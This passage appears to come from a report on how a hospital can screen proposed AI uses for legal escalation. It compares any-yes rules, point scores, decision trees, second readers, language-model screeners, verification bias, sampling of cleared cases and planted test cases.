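A rule that requires two criteria for escalation is most likely to miss projects that meet exactly two. If an officer recognises each criterion 70% of the time, independently, he finds both in only 49% of those projects. He finds at least two in 92% of the projects that meet four. The hospital's CV-ranking tool clearly involves scoring, and job applicants probably count as vulnerable because the employer has more power than they do. If the officer thinks "vulnerable" means only children and patients, he could count just one criterion and not escalate the tool.

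The guidelines reduce this risk by recommending an assessment whenever it is unclear whether the law requires one. They also recommend that an organisation that meets the criteria but decides against an assessment document its reasons and record the views of its data protection officer. Planned safeguards do not reduce the number of criteria met. The guidelines report no test of how accurately people apply the criteria.

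### How a score can hide a grave answer

A points system adds up answers about very different things, so many harmless answers can outweigh one serious one. Canada's federal government uses a points system for automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. An automated system is placed in one of four levels based on its share of those points, with boundaries at about 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels bring stricter duties.

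The questions about impact cover rights, health, economic interests and whether a decision can be reversed. Together they are worth 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, or "moderate impact". If it also had the maximum for the type of decision and for the project, it would reach 49% and still be Level II. No answer about impact can therefore put a system in a high level on its own, although a real system with such severe effects would probably score points in other sections too.

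Safeguards can lower the score further. Another 41 questions cover measures such as consultation and privacy protection, and a system that earns at least 80% of those points has 15% deducted from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points would fall from 56% to 48%, which would move it from Level III to Level II.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, which is the opposite of treating "not sure" as a yes. A department that knows little about a vendor's product could therefore get a lower score than one that investigated it thoroughly.

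These weaknesses matter less in Canada than they would in the hospital, because departments must consult their legal services from the concept stage, whatever the score. The score determines other duties, such as peer review and public notice. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an older version of the assessment, a machine-learning tool for employment insurance files scored 30 points and was rated Level I, which required neither. No published study appears to have compared the assessment's levels with independent expert judgements.

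A screening tool from the Canadian province of Alberta combines a score with an any-yes rule. Alberta Innovates' *ARECCI Ethics Screening Tool* (2025) helps project leaders in health care find out what kind of ethics review they need, and has four steps:

1. Three questions identify projects that clearly need a research ethics board. For example, the funder may require a review, or the project may test a new drug.
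2. Ten questions sort the remaining projects into research and quality improvement or evaluation.
3. A set of questions about risks to participants follows, with a different set for each kind of project. The set for quality improvement has 22 questions.
4. A summary score gives a risk category and a recommended review.

In the second step, answers can offset each other. Testing a hypothesis and using control groups point towards research, while aiming to improve practice at one site points towards quality improvement. A hospital project could easily do all three. Offsetting is reasonable here because the answers to all ten questions are evidence about one fact, the project's main purpose.

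Using a total is harder to justify in the third step, where the questions concern separate dangers. One question is whether the project will deliberately deceive participants. A note beside it advises the highest available level of review, which suggests that the total alone may not ensure that level. A project leader who looks only at the final category could miss the note.

Alberta Innovates' *ARECCI decision support tools* describes the tool as validated by expert consensus but gives no error rates. Ondrusek, Willison and colleagues (2015), in *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives*, criticise yes-or-no tools of this kind for ignoring context. A project that collects names only for consent forms gets the same "yes" as one that links names to its findings.

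Their own tool, for the agency Public Health Ontario, does not let harmless answers offset a risky one. Each answer to its 20 questions has a value from 0 to 3, and the highest value sets the level of review. A project at level 1 goes to a single reviewer, who can work from a short description and usually replies within days, while a project at level 3 goes to the full board. A quick first look has a lower *c* than a full review, so it is worthwhile at a lower probability of risk.

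Staff submitted 55 completed forms in the tool's first year, and 91% of the 22 users who answered a survey found it helpful. Ondrusek and colleagues had no accepted standard to check the levels against, so they could not count missed cases.

Arora, Loveday and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable Overview of Study Risk for Lead Investigators Needing Guidance (GOSLING)*, deliberately let some answers offset others in a tool for requests to use patient data. They do this to reward outside scrutiny and public involvement. Every project starts at 50, and each answer multiplies the score. Genetic data about children multiplies it by 1.25 and then 1.2, giving 75, which is above the high-risk threshold of 70. Ethics approval (0.85) and reviewed funding (0.9) then reduce it to 57, which is medium-risk, although the researchers will use the same data.

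But they also keep protective answers from cancelling out the most serious ones. Storing data on personal devices multiplies the score by ten, to 500, and all the protective answers on the form together could not bring that below 70. That answer is therefore enough to trigger escalation on its own, as it would be under an any-yes rule.

The tool separated low-, medium- and high-risk projects well in a test on 15 real and invented requests. However, the team had adjusted the weights and set the thresholds using the same projects, and the experts who judged the risks knew the scores. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the tool would handle new requests.

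Arora and colleagues publish their weights so that researchers can improve a project before submitting it, while Ondrusek and colleagues hide theirs so that the weights don't influence the answers. Hiding them seems safer for a hospital's first screen, where an officer can change an answer more easily than the vendor can change the product.

### Trees that people can remember

A fast-and-frugal tree is a set of a few questions in a fixed order, in which at least one answer to each question ends the process. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, describe a medical triage tree that New York's fire department used on 11 September 2001. The first question is whether an injured person can walk. Responders treat anyone who can walk as not needing urgent help and use further questions to assess the others.

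An any-yes form is also a fast-and-frugal tree, one in which every yes leads to review. The triage tree differs because its first question can clear someone immediately. On an intake form, such a question limits the sensitivity of the whole tree. For example, the first question might be "Does the product contain AI?", with a no clearing the product. If officers wrongly answer no for 10% of high-risk products, the tree can catch at most 90% of them. The vague first question in Hanif and colleagues' tree had this weakness.

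Doctors at the Michigan hospital first received a chart with about 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator. This tool allocated patients better than the doctors did, but they disliked using it because they did not understand it. Two researchers replaced it with a tree of three questions, starting with whether the electrocardiogram showed a certain anomaly.

Keller and colleagues tested whether such trees are easier to use. They taught 186 people, nearly all without military experience, to decide whether vehicles approaching a simulated checkpoint were hostile. Each person learned one of three methods: a fast-and-frugal tree, a complete tree that always required answers to all three questions, or a table of risks. The methods gave identical answers when people applied them correctly.

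| Aid | Average error rate | Later recalled it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-and-frugal tree | 10.1% | 93.5% |
| Complete tree | 12.6% | 79.0% |
| Risk table | 13.1% | 48.4% |

The experiment counted failures to follow the aid as errors, so it does not show that the tree identifies hostile vehicles correctly. A computerised intake form applies its rule automatically, so making the rule memorable would add little. But a short tree could help before anyone opens the form. A head of nursing who is about to paste CVs into a chatbot is more likely to remember "if it's about hiring, ask first" than a table of points.

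Decision trees can have high sensitivity, but usually with more false alarms. *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees* reports a four-question tree that identified 84% of the patients who became delirious after surgery and correctly cleared 46% of the others. It needed fewer than two answers per patient on average. These results come from the same 394 patients the researchers used to build the tree, so the tree would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

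### Adding a single-answer trigger to a score

Hospitals have some experience combining a total score with a trigger for a single grave answer. The National Early Warning Score adds points for abnormal pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs. According to *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, a total of up to four points means low risk, and seven or more calls for a rapid response team. A patient whose only abnormal sign is extreme gets three points, so the total alone would rate them low-risk.

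*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* measured what happens when one such sign is enough to raise an alarm. The researchers added this trigger to a modified score for frail older patients, which otherwise raised an alarm at five points. In a 24-bed ward, the trigger detected about one more true event every ten days and raised about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. By the cost rule, it is worthwhile if missing an event is more than 13 times as bad as a needless check and staff have time for the extra alarms. Better detection may still not help patients. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that reviews and randomised trials have found no clear clinical benefit from early warning scores.

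The University of Rochester Medical Center's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* uses two rules for AI projects. It recommends a pause and a consultation if a team answers "no" or "unclear" to more than two items in any section. A single "no" to a critical safeguard, marked with an asterisk, should stop the project immediately. An "unclear" on a critical safeguard does not stop the project, although the team probably needs advice just as much.

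The purchasing officer's form could use a similar mix. A single "yes" or "not sure" about a listed use would escalate the project. The hospital could count lesser concerns, such as an unfamiliar vendor or an unusually large dataset, and escalate when there are two or more. The compliance office could use the total to decide which forms to read first.

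## Who should answer, and does a second reader or an AI model help?

A project lead usually knows the most about a proposed AI use but also wants it to go ahead. Researchers have the same conflict when they judge their own studies, so the US health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) advises against letting them decide alone that a study is exempt from review by an institutional review board (IRB). The regulations allow them to decide alone, but require accurate decisions so that every non-exempt study reaches an IRB.

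OHRP accepts that an institution might let investigators decide whether their own research is exempt, provided it protects against both their conflicts of interest and their lack of detailed knowledge of the regulations. Its example is a checklist for certain exempt categories, with questions that an investigator can easily answer yes or no. The investigator could file the checklist with supporting documents and start work at once. OHRP would judge such a system by whether its decisions are correct.

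### Self-interest or ignorance?

Clearer questions help a project lead who misunderstands the rules. They help much less when the lead understands the rules but reads every doubtful point in her own favour, and in that case the hospital needs someone else to answer the questions.

Self-interest should lead people to clear cases they should flag, while ignorance should produce errors in both directions. Cornell's researchers routinely requested exemptions they did not need, which wasted their time, so self-interest cannot explain those mistakes. Participants in Hanif and colleagues' experiment missed cases even though they had no stake in the systems they classified. The two NeurIPS committees had little reason to overlook an ethical problem, yet each flagged mostly papers that the other had passed. Ignorance and inattention are therefore enough to produce many missed cases, though it is unknown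 how many more self-interest adds.

A self-interested answer can still be honest. In a survey of 11,050 researchers, *Bounded research ethicality* found that respondents, on average, rated themselves as better than other researchers at following good research practice. A researcher who believes this may sincerely think her own study is harmless. The survey did not ask anyone to classify a study, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

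A hospital could separate the two causes by asking project leads to screen their own proposals and one another's, from the same written descriptions. Suppose the leads miss 12 of 40 high-risk projects when screening their own, and uninvolved colleagues miss 8 of the same 40. The four extra misses would suggest self-interest. The effect of self-interest could be larger than that, because the leads know more about their own projects and should have missed fewer. No one appears to have published such a test for AI or for research ethics.

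Until someone does, dividing the work makes sense. The head of nursing can describe what her staff will do with the software, since only she knows. The purchasing officer, who gains less from a quick approval, can then answer the screening questions.

### Training and experience

The best evidence on training and second readers comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study on a question. They first read thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies to examine in full. As with an intake form, the reader applies written criteria to a short description, and a study they wrongly discard may never be looked at again.

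Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) collected four evaluations of reviewers who screened abstracts alone. The six experienced reviewers missed a median of 3% of the relevant studies (range 0% to 21%), and the three less experienced ones missed a median of 13% (range 0% to 58%). With only nine reviewers, one or two poor screeners could easily account for the difference.

Experience also differs from a training course. Every participant in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) completed a training exercise first. Neither study compared trained screeners with untrained ones, so the benefit of a short course remains unmeasured.

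Most hospital staff would gain experience slowly. If 100 people each complete ten forms a year and 5% of projects are high-risk, the average person would see one high-risk project every two years. Five dedicated screeners would each handle 200 projects a year, ten of them high-risk. They would know less about each project, which is another reason to start with the project lead's description.

### What a second reader adds

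Gartlehner and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question. They randomly assigned 280 people to screen 100 abstracts each, on either a drug topic or a public health topic, and scored nearly 25,000 decisions against two published reviews. About 12 people screened each abstract, so the researchers could compare the accuracy of one reader with that of two.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
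|---|---|---|
| One reader | 86.6% | 79.2% |
| Two readers | 97.5% | 68.7% |

The second reader caught about 81% of the studies the first reader had missed, which reduced the share of missed studies from 13.4% to 2.5%. That is close to the 86.6% the second reader would have caught if the two readers' errors had been completely independent.

If the same rates held in the hospital, a second screener who read the 865 cleared projects would find about eight of the ten missed cases. The screener would also wrongly flag about 113 of the 855 harmless projects, or about 14 for each missed case found.

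The hospital would probably gain less than that. An abstract usually gives both readers the facts they need, but a misleading brochure could fool both purchasing officers. If that happens in six of the ten missed cases, a second officer who catches 81% of the other four would find only about three.

According to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, screening with one reader takes about 60% less time than screening with two. Adding a second reader therefore makes screening take about two and a half times as long, perhaps partly because the two readers have to settle their disagreements.

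The hospital could save some of this time by using a second reader only for the more doubtful clearances. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* tested rules that let one reader discard an abstract if it failed several criteria or failed a more objective one. These rules kept between 98% and 100% of the eligible studies. On an intake form, one reader could clear many projects on the fairly objective ground that "the product handles no information about people", but a second reader should check any clearance based on "the product doesn't influence the decision".

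A supervisor's signature on a completed form is a weaker check than a second independent reading, because the supervisor sees the first answer before forming a view. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* advises that the two readers work independently, without seeing each other's ratings.

The second reader does not have to be an expert. *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews* reports that a crowd of volunteers wrongly rejected only 4 of 109 relevant studies in four rapid reviews on COVID-19. This result is for the crowd as a whole, so it does not show how accurate one volunteer would be.

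### People miss rare things

A second reader who checks cleared projects will see very few that need review, and psychologists have found that people often overlook a target when it is rare. In a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

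The finding has held up well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they answered "present", but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not clearly change. As a result, they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be an overestimate.

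Experts are also more likely to miss a case when such cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in the normal workload than in that session.

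Rarer kinds of target also seem easier to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including forcing people to wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. The evidence on having two people search is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that two searchers working together did not help in an early test of seven remedies. Gartlehner and colleagues' readers worked independently,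 which may explain some of the difference in results.

Adding extra targets and telling people afterwards whether they found them has repeatedly reduced misses. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 practice displays with feedback helped them find more of the real targets, with very few false alarms. But when the students searched for two different letters, the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often in the practice displays. A hospital that practised only on hiring tools might therefore get no better at noticing software for emergency triage. Practice cases may also add little where two people already read everything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that practice cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

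### Does the effect apply to forms?

The effect is probably weaker for the purchasing officer than in these experiments. He completes a form every few weeks instead of judging hundreds of images in an hour. The form also asks about each listed use every time, so he does not have to remember the rare ones. His task most resembles the experiments when he faces a long column of questions and the answer is nearly always no. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses in rare-target searches were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. A form could give the officer that chance by showing him all his answers before he submits them.

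When people judge descriptions instead of searching images, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people coloured dots, and as blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. In another of their experiments, described in the Harvard Gazette (2018), participants acted as members of an IRB. As the researchers reduced the number of unethical proposals, participants began to judge innocuous ones unethical. On an intake form, that would mean more false alarms rather than more misses.

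Feedback seems to explain much of the contrast. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people widened the rare category when they got no feedback, but narrowed it when they were told after each answer whether they were right. An intake form gives unhelpful feedback because it reveals false alarms but not missed cases. In the hospital example, 95 of the 135 projects that the officer escalates are harmless. If the lawyers tell him so each time, he could gradually become more reluctant to escalate, although no study appears to have tested this.

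The second reader's situation is closer to the laboratory, because only 10 of the 865 cleared projects (1.2%) are high-risk. The hospital could mix the 135 escalated projects back into his pile without marking them. He would read 16% more forms, but 5% of the pile would be high-risk, and he could no longer assume that his colleague had cleared every project in it.

### AI models as second readers

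A language model can read all 865 forms without the boredom that affects human readers. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* points out that a model processes each abstract separately under the same instructions, so its earlier decisions do not affect later ones. This removes the drift that can occur in people when the cases they are looking for are rare. However, a model can still misjudge the same kind of project every time.

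In systematic reviews, models are roughly as sensitive as one human reader, but the results vary a great deal:

- *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* concludes that models match the 86.6% sensitivity of a single person but raise more false alarms.
- *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 99% on 370 abstracts. The misses mostly involved abstracts that did not clearly describe the methods or patients.
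- *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* measured 67.5% for the model LLaMA 3.3 and 80% for LLaMA 4 Scout, too low to let either discard studies alone.
- In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o kept every study that the final review included. But it kept between 58% and 100% of those that human readers had kept at the abstract stage.

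The GPT-4o result depends on what counts as a miss. Some of the abstracts that only the humans kept were kept as a precaution that proved unnecessary. An escalation trigger is meant to produce such precautions, so the lower figures, which count these abstracts as misses, may be more relevant for a compliance office.

### How models classify AI uses

Tests on the AI Act itself are less reassuring than their headline figures. In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) had a model assign risk classes to 138 short descriptions of facial recognition uses. Three compliance experts labelled 18 of the uses, and the researchers labelled the rest. These labels matched the model's in 90% of cases. In the 14 disagreements, the human labellers found too little information to decide, while the model answered "low risk".

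The published totals are 10 prohibited uses, 66 high-risk ones and 62 with limited or low risk. These appear to be the model's labels, because they include no category for unclear cases. If unclear uses should go to a lawyer, 90 of the 138 uses needed review. The model escalated 76 of them, a sensitivity of 84%, and raised no false alarms. Of the 62 uses it would have cleared, 14 needed review, a false omission rate of 23%.

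The instructions probably contributed to this. Bogucka and colleagues used a prompt from Herdel and colleagues' *ExploreGen* (2024) that has the model expand a short description into a hypothetical AI system before classifying it, so the model invents the missing facts. The prompt then allows only "prohibited", "high risk" or, if neither applies, "limited or low risk", with no option for insufficient information. A form without a "not sure" box has the same fault, which is just as easy to correct in a prompt.

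*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) examined 138 uses of phones and wearable devices and found errors in the same direction. The model's labels matched those of two of the researchers for 85% of the uses. The others, about 21, were all high-risk uses that the model labelled "low risk". Its sensitivity was between 74% and 79%, depending on whether the published totals are the model's labels or the corrected ones.

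A newer test, in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026), reports results for each class. One model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote 339 scenarios, and another, mistral-small3.2, classified them with access to relevant articles of the Act. In the table below, the third column shows the share of scenarios in each class that mistral-small3.2 recognised, and the fourth shows how often it was right when it named that class.

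| Correct class | Scenarios | Recognised | Right when named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The model chose the right class for only 71% of scenarios overall, but most of its errors were calling minimal-risk systems limited-risk, which would not affect escalation. Converting the percentages into counts gives at most about 18 missed cases among the 156 prohibited and high-risk scenarios, so its sensitivity as an escalation screen was at least 88%. Its specificity was between about 85% and 95%. Overall accuracy therefore understates how well the model would work as a first screen, whereas it overstated this for Hanif and colleagues' decision tree.

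But these scenarios are easier to classify than a real form. The model that wrote them had to make each one fit a given class, so many state the decisive fact openly. One describes a system that influences shoppers "without their conscious awareness", which is almost the wording of the prohibition. A vendor would not describe its product that way. The correct labels also come from the instructions given to the model, and no legal expert checked them individually. Davvetas and colleagues present the test as a demonstration, not a full evaluation.

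No study appears to have published results by risk class for a leading current model. The closest, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), tests legal knowledge with 110 open questions about the Act. OpenAI's gpt-5.5, given excerpts from the law, answered 89% fully correctly. When a simulated user objected that the answer might contain invented facts, the figure stayed at 89%. With web search instead of the excerpts, it fell from 89% to 85%. Five developers entered purpose-built assistants, and only two of these scored better overall than the general model, so a hospital should not assume that a specialised product is more reliable.

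The assistants most often failed the question of whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The graders wanted a clear no and marked "not necessarily" as wrong. But such a system is still high-risk if it profiles people, so "not necessarily" seems the better answer. It is also safer on an intake form, because it would send the project to a lawyer.

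### Three ways to combine a person and a model

In the first arrangement, the model drafts the answers and the purchasing officer corrects them. This saves him time, and a model given a long product manual may find a ranking function that he would overlook. But a wrong draft can also lead him to abandon a correct answer. For the interview assistant, he would have answered yes when asked whether it plays any part in hiring, because he knew why the head of nursing wanted it. A model given only the brochure might draft "No, it schedules meetings". If he accepts that draft, the hospital misses a case that he would have escalated without the model.

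In the second arrangement, the officer answers first and the model then comments. The comment might lead him to correct a mistaken no, but also to withdraw a correct yes. Even a good warning may have no effect if he can dismiss it. In Schnitzer and colleagues' study, few users looked up the expert's contact details, so it is risky to rely on an officer who is unsure to seek expert help.

In the third, the officer and the model answer separately, and a yes or "not sure" from either escalates the project. This applies the any-yes rule to readers instead of questions. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* calls this combining decisions "in parallel", as opposed to "in series", where both must agree.

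The third arrangement is the only one that cannot lower sensitivity. Every project that the officer escalates goes to a lawyer regardless of the model's output, so the model can only add projects for the lawyer to review. This holds only if the officer answers before he sees the model's output and the form then locks his answers.

The drawback is more false alarms. Suppose the officer and the model each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their false alarms are independent.

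| Arrangement | Missed cases (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Projects to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 10 | 95 | 135 |
| Both must agree | 18 | 10 | 42 |
| Either can escalate, independent misses | 2 | 181 | 229 |
| Either can escalate, model finds 3 of the officer's 10 misses | 7 | 181 | 224 |

If the officer and the model miss projects independently, the hospital gets about 11 extra false alarms for each missed case it avoids. If they mostly miss the same projects, it gets about 29. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the model's specificity, because the model would read 855 harmless projects that the officer has already cleared. At 99% specificity, the figure from the 370 abstracts, it would add only about nine false alarms in total.

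To reduce the number of cases that both the human reader and the model miss, the hospital should give the model the vendor's technical documents as well as the officer's summary. It should also tell the model not to guess and let it answer "cannot tell", which would escalate the project. The form should keep the first version of every description, because a project lead could otherwise reword a description until the model clears it.

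The guarantee covers only the answers the officer gives. If he knows that a model will check his work, he may read the brochure less carefully, and the model would then have to make up for his extra misses.

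## How can an organisation find the cases it wrongly cleared?

If the purchasing officer and the model both clear a project, the compliance office has no reason to look at it again, so its records make the screen look better than it is. In the running example, the lawyers see only the 40 high-risk projects that the form escalated, so the form appears to have caught every high-risk project. Even if complaints later expose three of the ten missed cases, the form's apparent sensitivity falls only to 93% (40 of 43), while its true sensitivity is 80% (40 of 50).

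Medical researchers call it verification bias when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test than those who test negative. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found by biopsy | Cancers expected in the whole group |
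|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five missed cancers represent about 50. Scaling up the detected cancers in the same way gives about 67, so the sensitivity is about 57% (67 of 117). *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this problem, called verification bias.

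### Reading a random sample

Experts can review a random sample of the cleared cases, much as Hall and colleagues did with exempt protocols. Finding no wrongly cleared cases in the sample doesn't rule them out among the rest. If a share *p* of all cleared cases were wrongly cleared, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes none of them is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a sample with none gives 95% confidence that the share is no higher than 3/*n*.

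If the lawyers read 150 of the hospital's 865 cleared cases and find nothing wrong, the upper limit on the share wrongly cleared is 3/150, or 2%, which is about 17 missed cases. With the 40 that the form caught, that would make 57 high-risk projects, so the form could be missing nearly a third of them. The rule sets the limit slightly too high when the sample is a large part of the whole, and an exact calculation here gives a limit of 15 missed cases.

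The hospital in fact missed ten cases. The next table shows what it would probably find by checking a sample of 150 cleared cases. Each miss in the sample represents about 5.8 misses among all 865 cleared cases (865/150).

| Misses in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses in total | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 6 | 87% |
| 2 | 30% | 12 | 78% |
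| 3 | 17% | 17 | 70% |
| 4 or more | 8% | 23 or more | 63% or less |

Adding or removing one project changes the estimate by several percentage points. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in medicine. A published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced that to 70%. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds few misses.

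A larger sample would help, but it would take the lawyers more time. To be 95% confident that no more than five cases were missed, they would have to read about 340 cleared projects, two and a half times the number they already review, and find no misses. They could instead read 150 a year and combine the results for as long as the form stays the same. Two years with no misses would lower the upper limit on the miss rate from 2% to 1%.

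The lawyers' own mistakes matter more here than in ordinary reviews. If they wrongly mark 5% of harmless projects as high-risk, the sample will contain about seven false misses and only one or two real ones, so the hospital will estimate about 50 missed cases instead of ten. A second lawyer should confirm each apparent miss before anyone counts it.

Lawyers may also skim the sample because they expect to find nothing. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that results can be biased in either direction when two groups get different reference tests. As it can for a second reader, the hospital can mix the cleared and escalated projects. The lawyers should then judge them all from the same kinds of documents, without seeing the officer's answers.

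### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Some cleared cases deserve more suspicion than others. These include cases where the officer changed an answer before submitting the form or copied the vendor's description word for word, and cases from departments such as personnel and emergency care, where listed uses are more common. Suppose 200 of the 865 cleared cases meet at least one of these criteria, and those 200 contain eight of the ten misses. The lawyers still read 150 cases, but take 100 of them from the 200.

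| Group | Cleared cases | Sampled | Each miss counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Other | 665 | 50 | 13.3 |

On average, this sample gives the compliance office about four wrongly cleared cases to use as examples of what went wrong, while a simple random sample of the same size gives it fewer than two.

The last column gives each group's weight, which is the number of cleared cases divided by the number sampled. If the lawyers find four misses in the doubtful group and none in the other, the estimate is 4 × 2, or eight misses. Ignoring the weights and scaling up 4 in 150 to all cleared cases would give 23. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the same principle to medical tests.

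The lawyers learn less about the other 665 projects when they sample doubtful forms more heavily. If they find no misses in a sample of 50, the miss rate could still be 6%, or about 40 missed cases. Heavier sampling of doubtful forms is therefore better for finding faults in the questions, but a simple random sample is better for showing that few misses remain.

Either way, the organisation has to randomly select which forms the lawyers read within each group. A lawyer who notices an odd form outside the sample should review it but leave it out of the estimate, because her chance of picking it is unknown.

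### What universities check after approval

Many universities check studies after approving them, which they call post-approval monitoring, and some also check studies they have exempted. Rutgers University (2025) monitors both exempt and non-exempt research, including studies that have ended. According to the University of Illinois' *Post-Approval Monitoring*, every study there is subject to monitoring, and staff choose some at random. According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Post-Approval Monitoring*, staff select studies by risk, by whether they enrol vulnerable people and by the type of review, including classroom exemptions. These criteria resemble the heavier sampling described above. Staff also add some studies at random.

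Elsewhere, routine monitoring leaves out the cleared cases. A draft procedure at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2025) applies only to non-exempt research. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *1.21 Post-Approval Monitoring of Research* also limits routine monitoring to non-exempt studies, although complaints, reports from outside agencies and signs of noncompliance can prompt a separate audit. A university that monitors only non-exempt studies is unlikely to discover that it wrongly exempted a study, which is another example of verification bias.

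Few findings have been published, and most are not about classification. Ohio State University's *Five questions with Meliha Rahmani* (2021) reports 75 reviews in fiscal year 2021, of which 30% led to an amendment or an event report. The figure does not separate exempt studies from others, and a study can need an amendment even if it was classified correctly. Oklahoma State University's *Post Approval Monitoring* lists common problems, including missing pages from consent forms and changes that researchers made without IRB approval. Unapproved changes are more relevant to AI, since a correct clearance can become wrong when the project changes.

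Rahmani, who runs the Ohio State programme, says that researchers often find problems themselves once they hear that a review is coming. A hospital could use this by telling project leads when the lawyers have picked their forms for review and asking what has changed. Illinois lets some research teams audit their own studies, but a researcher who misread a definition the first time will probably misread it again, so the hospital should not rely on the project leads' answers alone.

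### Planted test cases

A sample of cleared cases gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity because it contains few misses. Planted test cases avoid that problem. The compliance office writes up projects whose correct answer it already knows and mixes them into the screeners' ordinary work, as researchers did when they slipped breast scans into a hospital's workload.

If officers escalate 16 of 20 planted high-risk projects, the form's sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. The interval is wide, but to get an equally precise estimate from real projects, the hospital would have to wait for 20 high-risk ones and find all those that officers missed. The test should also include harmless planted projects, so that it measures false alarms and officers cannot pass by escalating everything unfamiliar.

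Planted cases can easily be too simple. An invented brochure that plainly describes a ranking function is a much easier test than a real one that mentions "smart candidate lists" once. The best material is a real missed case with the names changed and the vendor's omissions left in. One person also has to keep track of the planted projects so that the hospital doesn't buy one by mistake.

These tests measure only what happens after a project reaches the form. To test what happens before that, someone has to pose as a person with a problem, as the New York auditors did in their test calls.

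### What should reopen a cleared case

A clearance covers one use of one version of a product. Five kinds of change should send it back to the form.

| What changed | Example at the hospital | Who might notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Software that books training courses starts to suggest whom to promote | The department head |
| Data | A rota tool that used only availability begins to use punctuality records | Whoever controls the records |
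| People affected | A credit check on suppliers is extended to patients who want to pay in instalments | The finance office |
| Model or vendor function | An update to the CV database adds a ranking | IT staff |
| Complaint or incident | A rejected applicant says that no recruiter ever saw her CV | The complaints office |

The first three changes can turn a harmless use into a listed one without any change to the software. The hospital may then also become the provider, as it would if its staff used a general chatbot for recruitment. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, the original provider has to give the hospital technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a restriction could therefore take on a provider's duties without any right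 to the documents it needs to meet them. Data Protection Report advises organisations to use technical controls as well as policies to prevent this.

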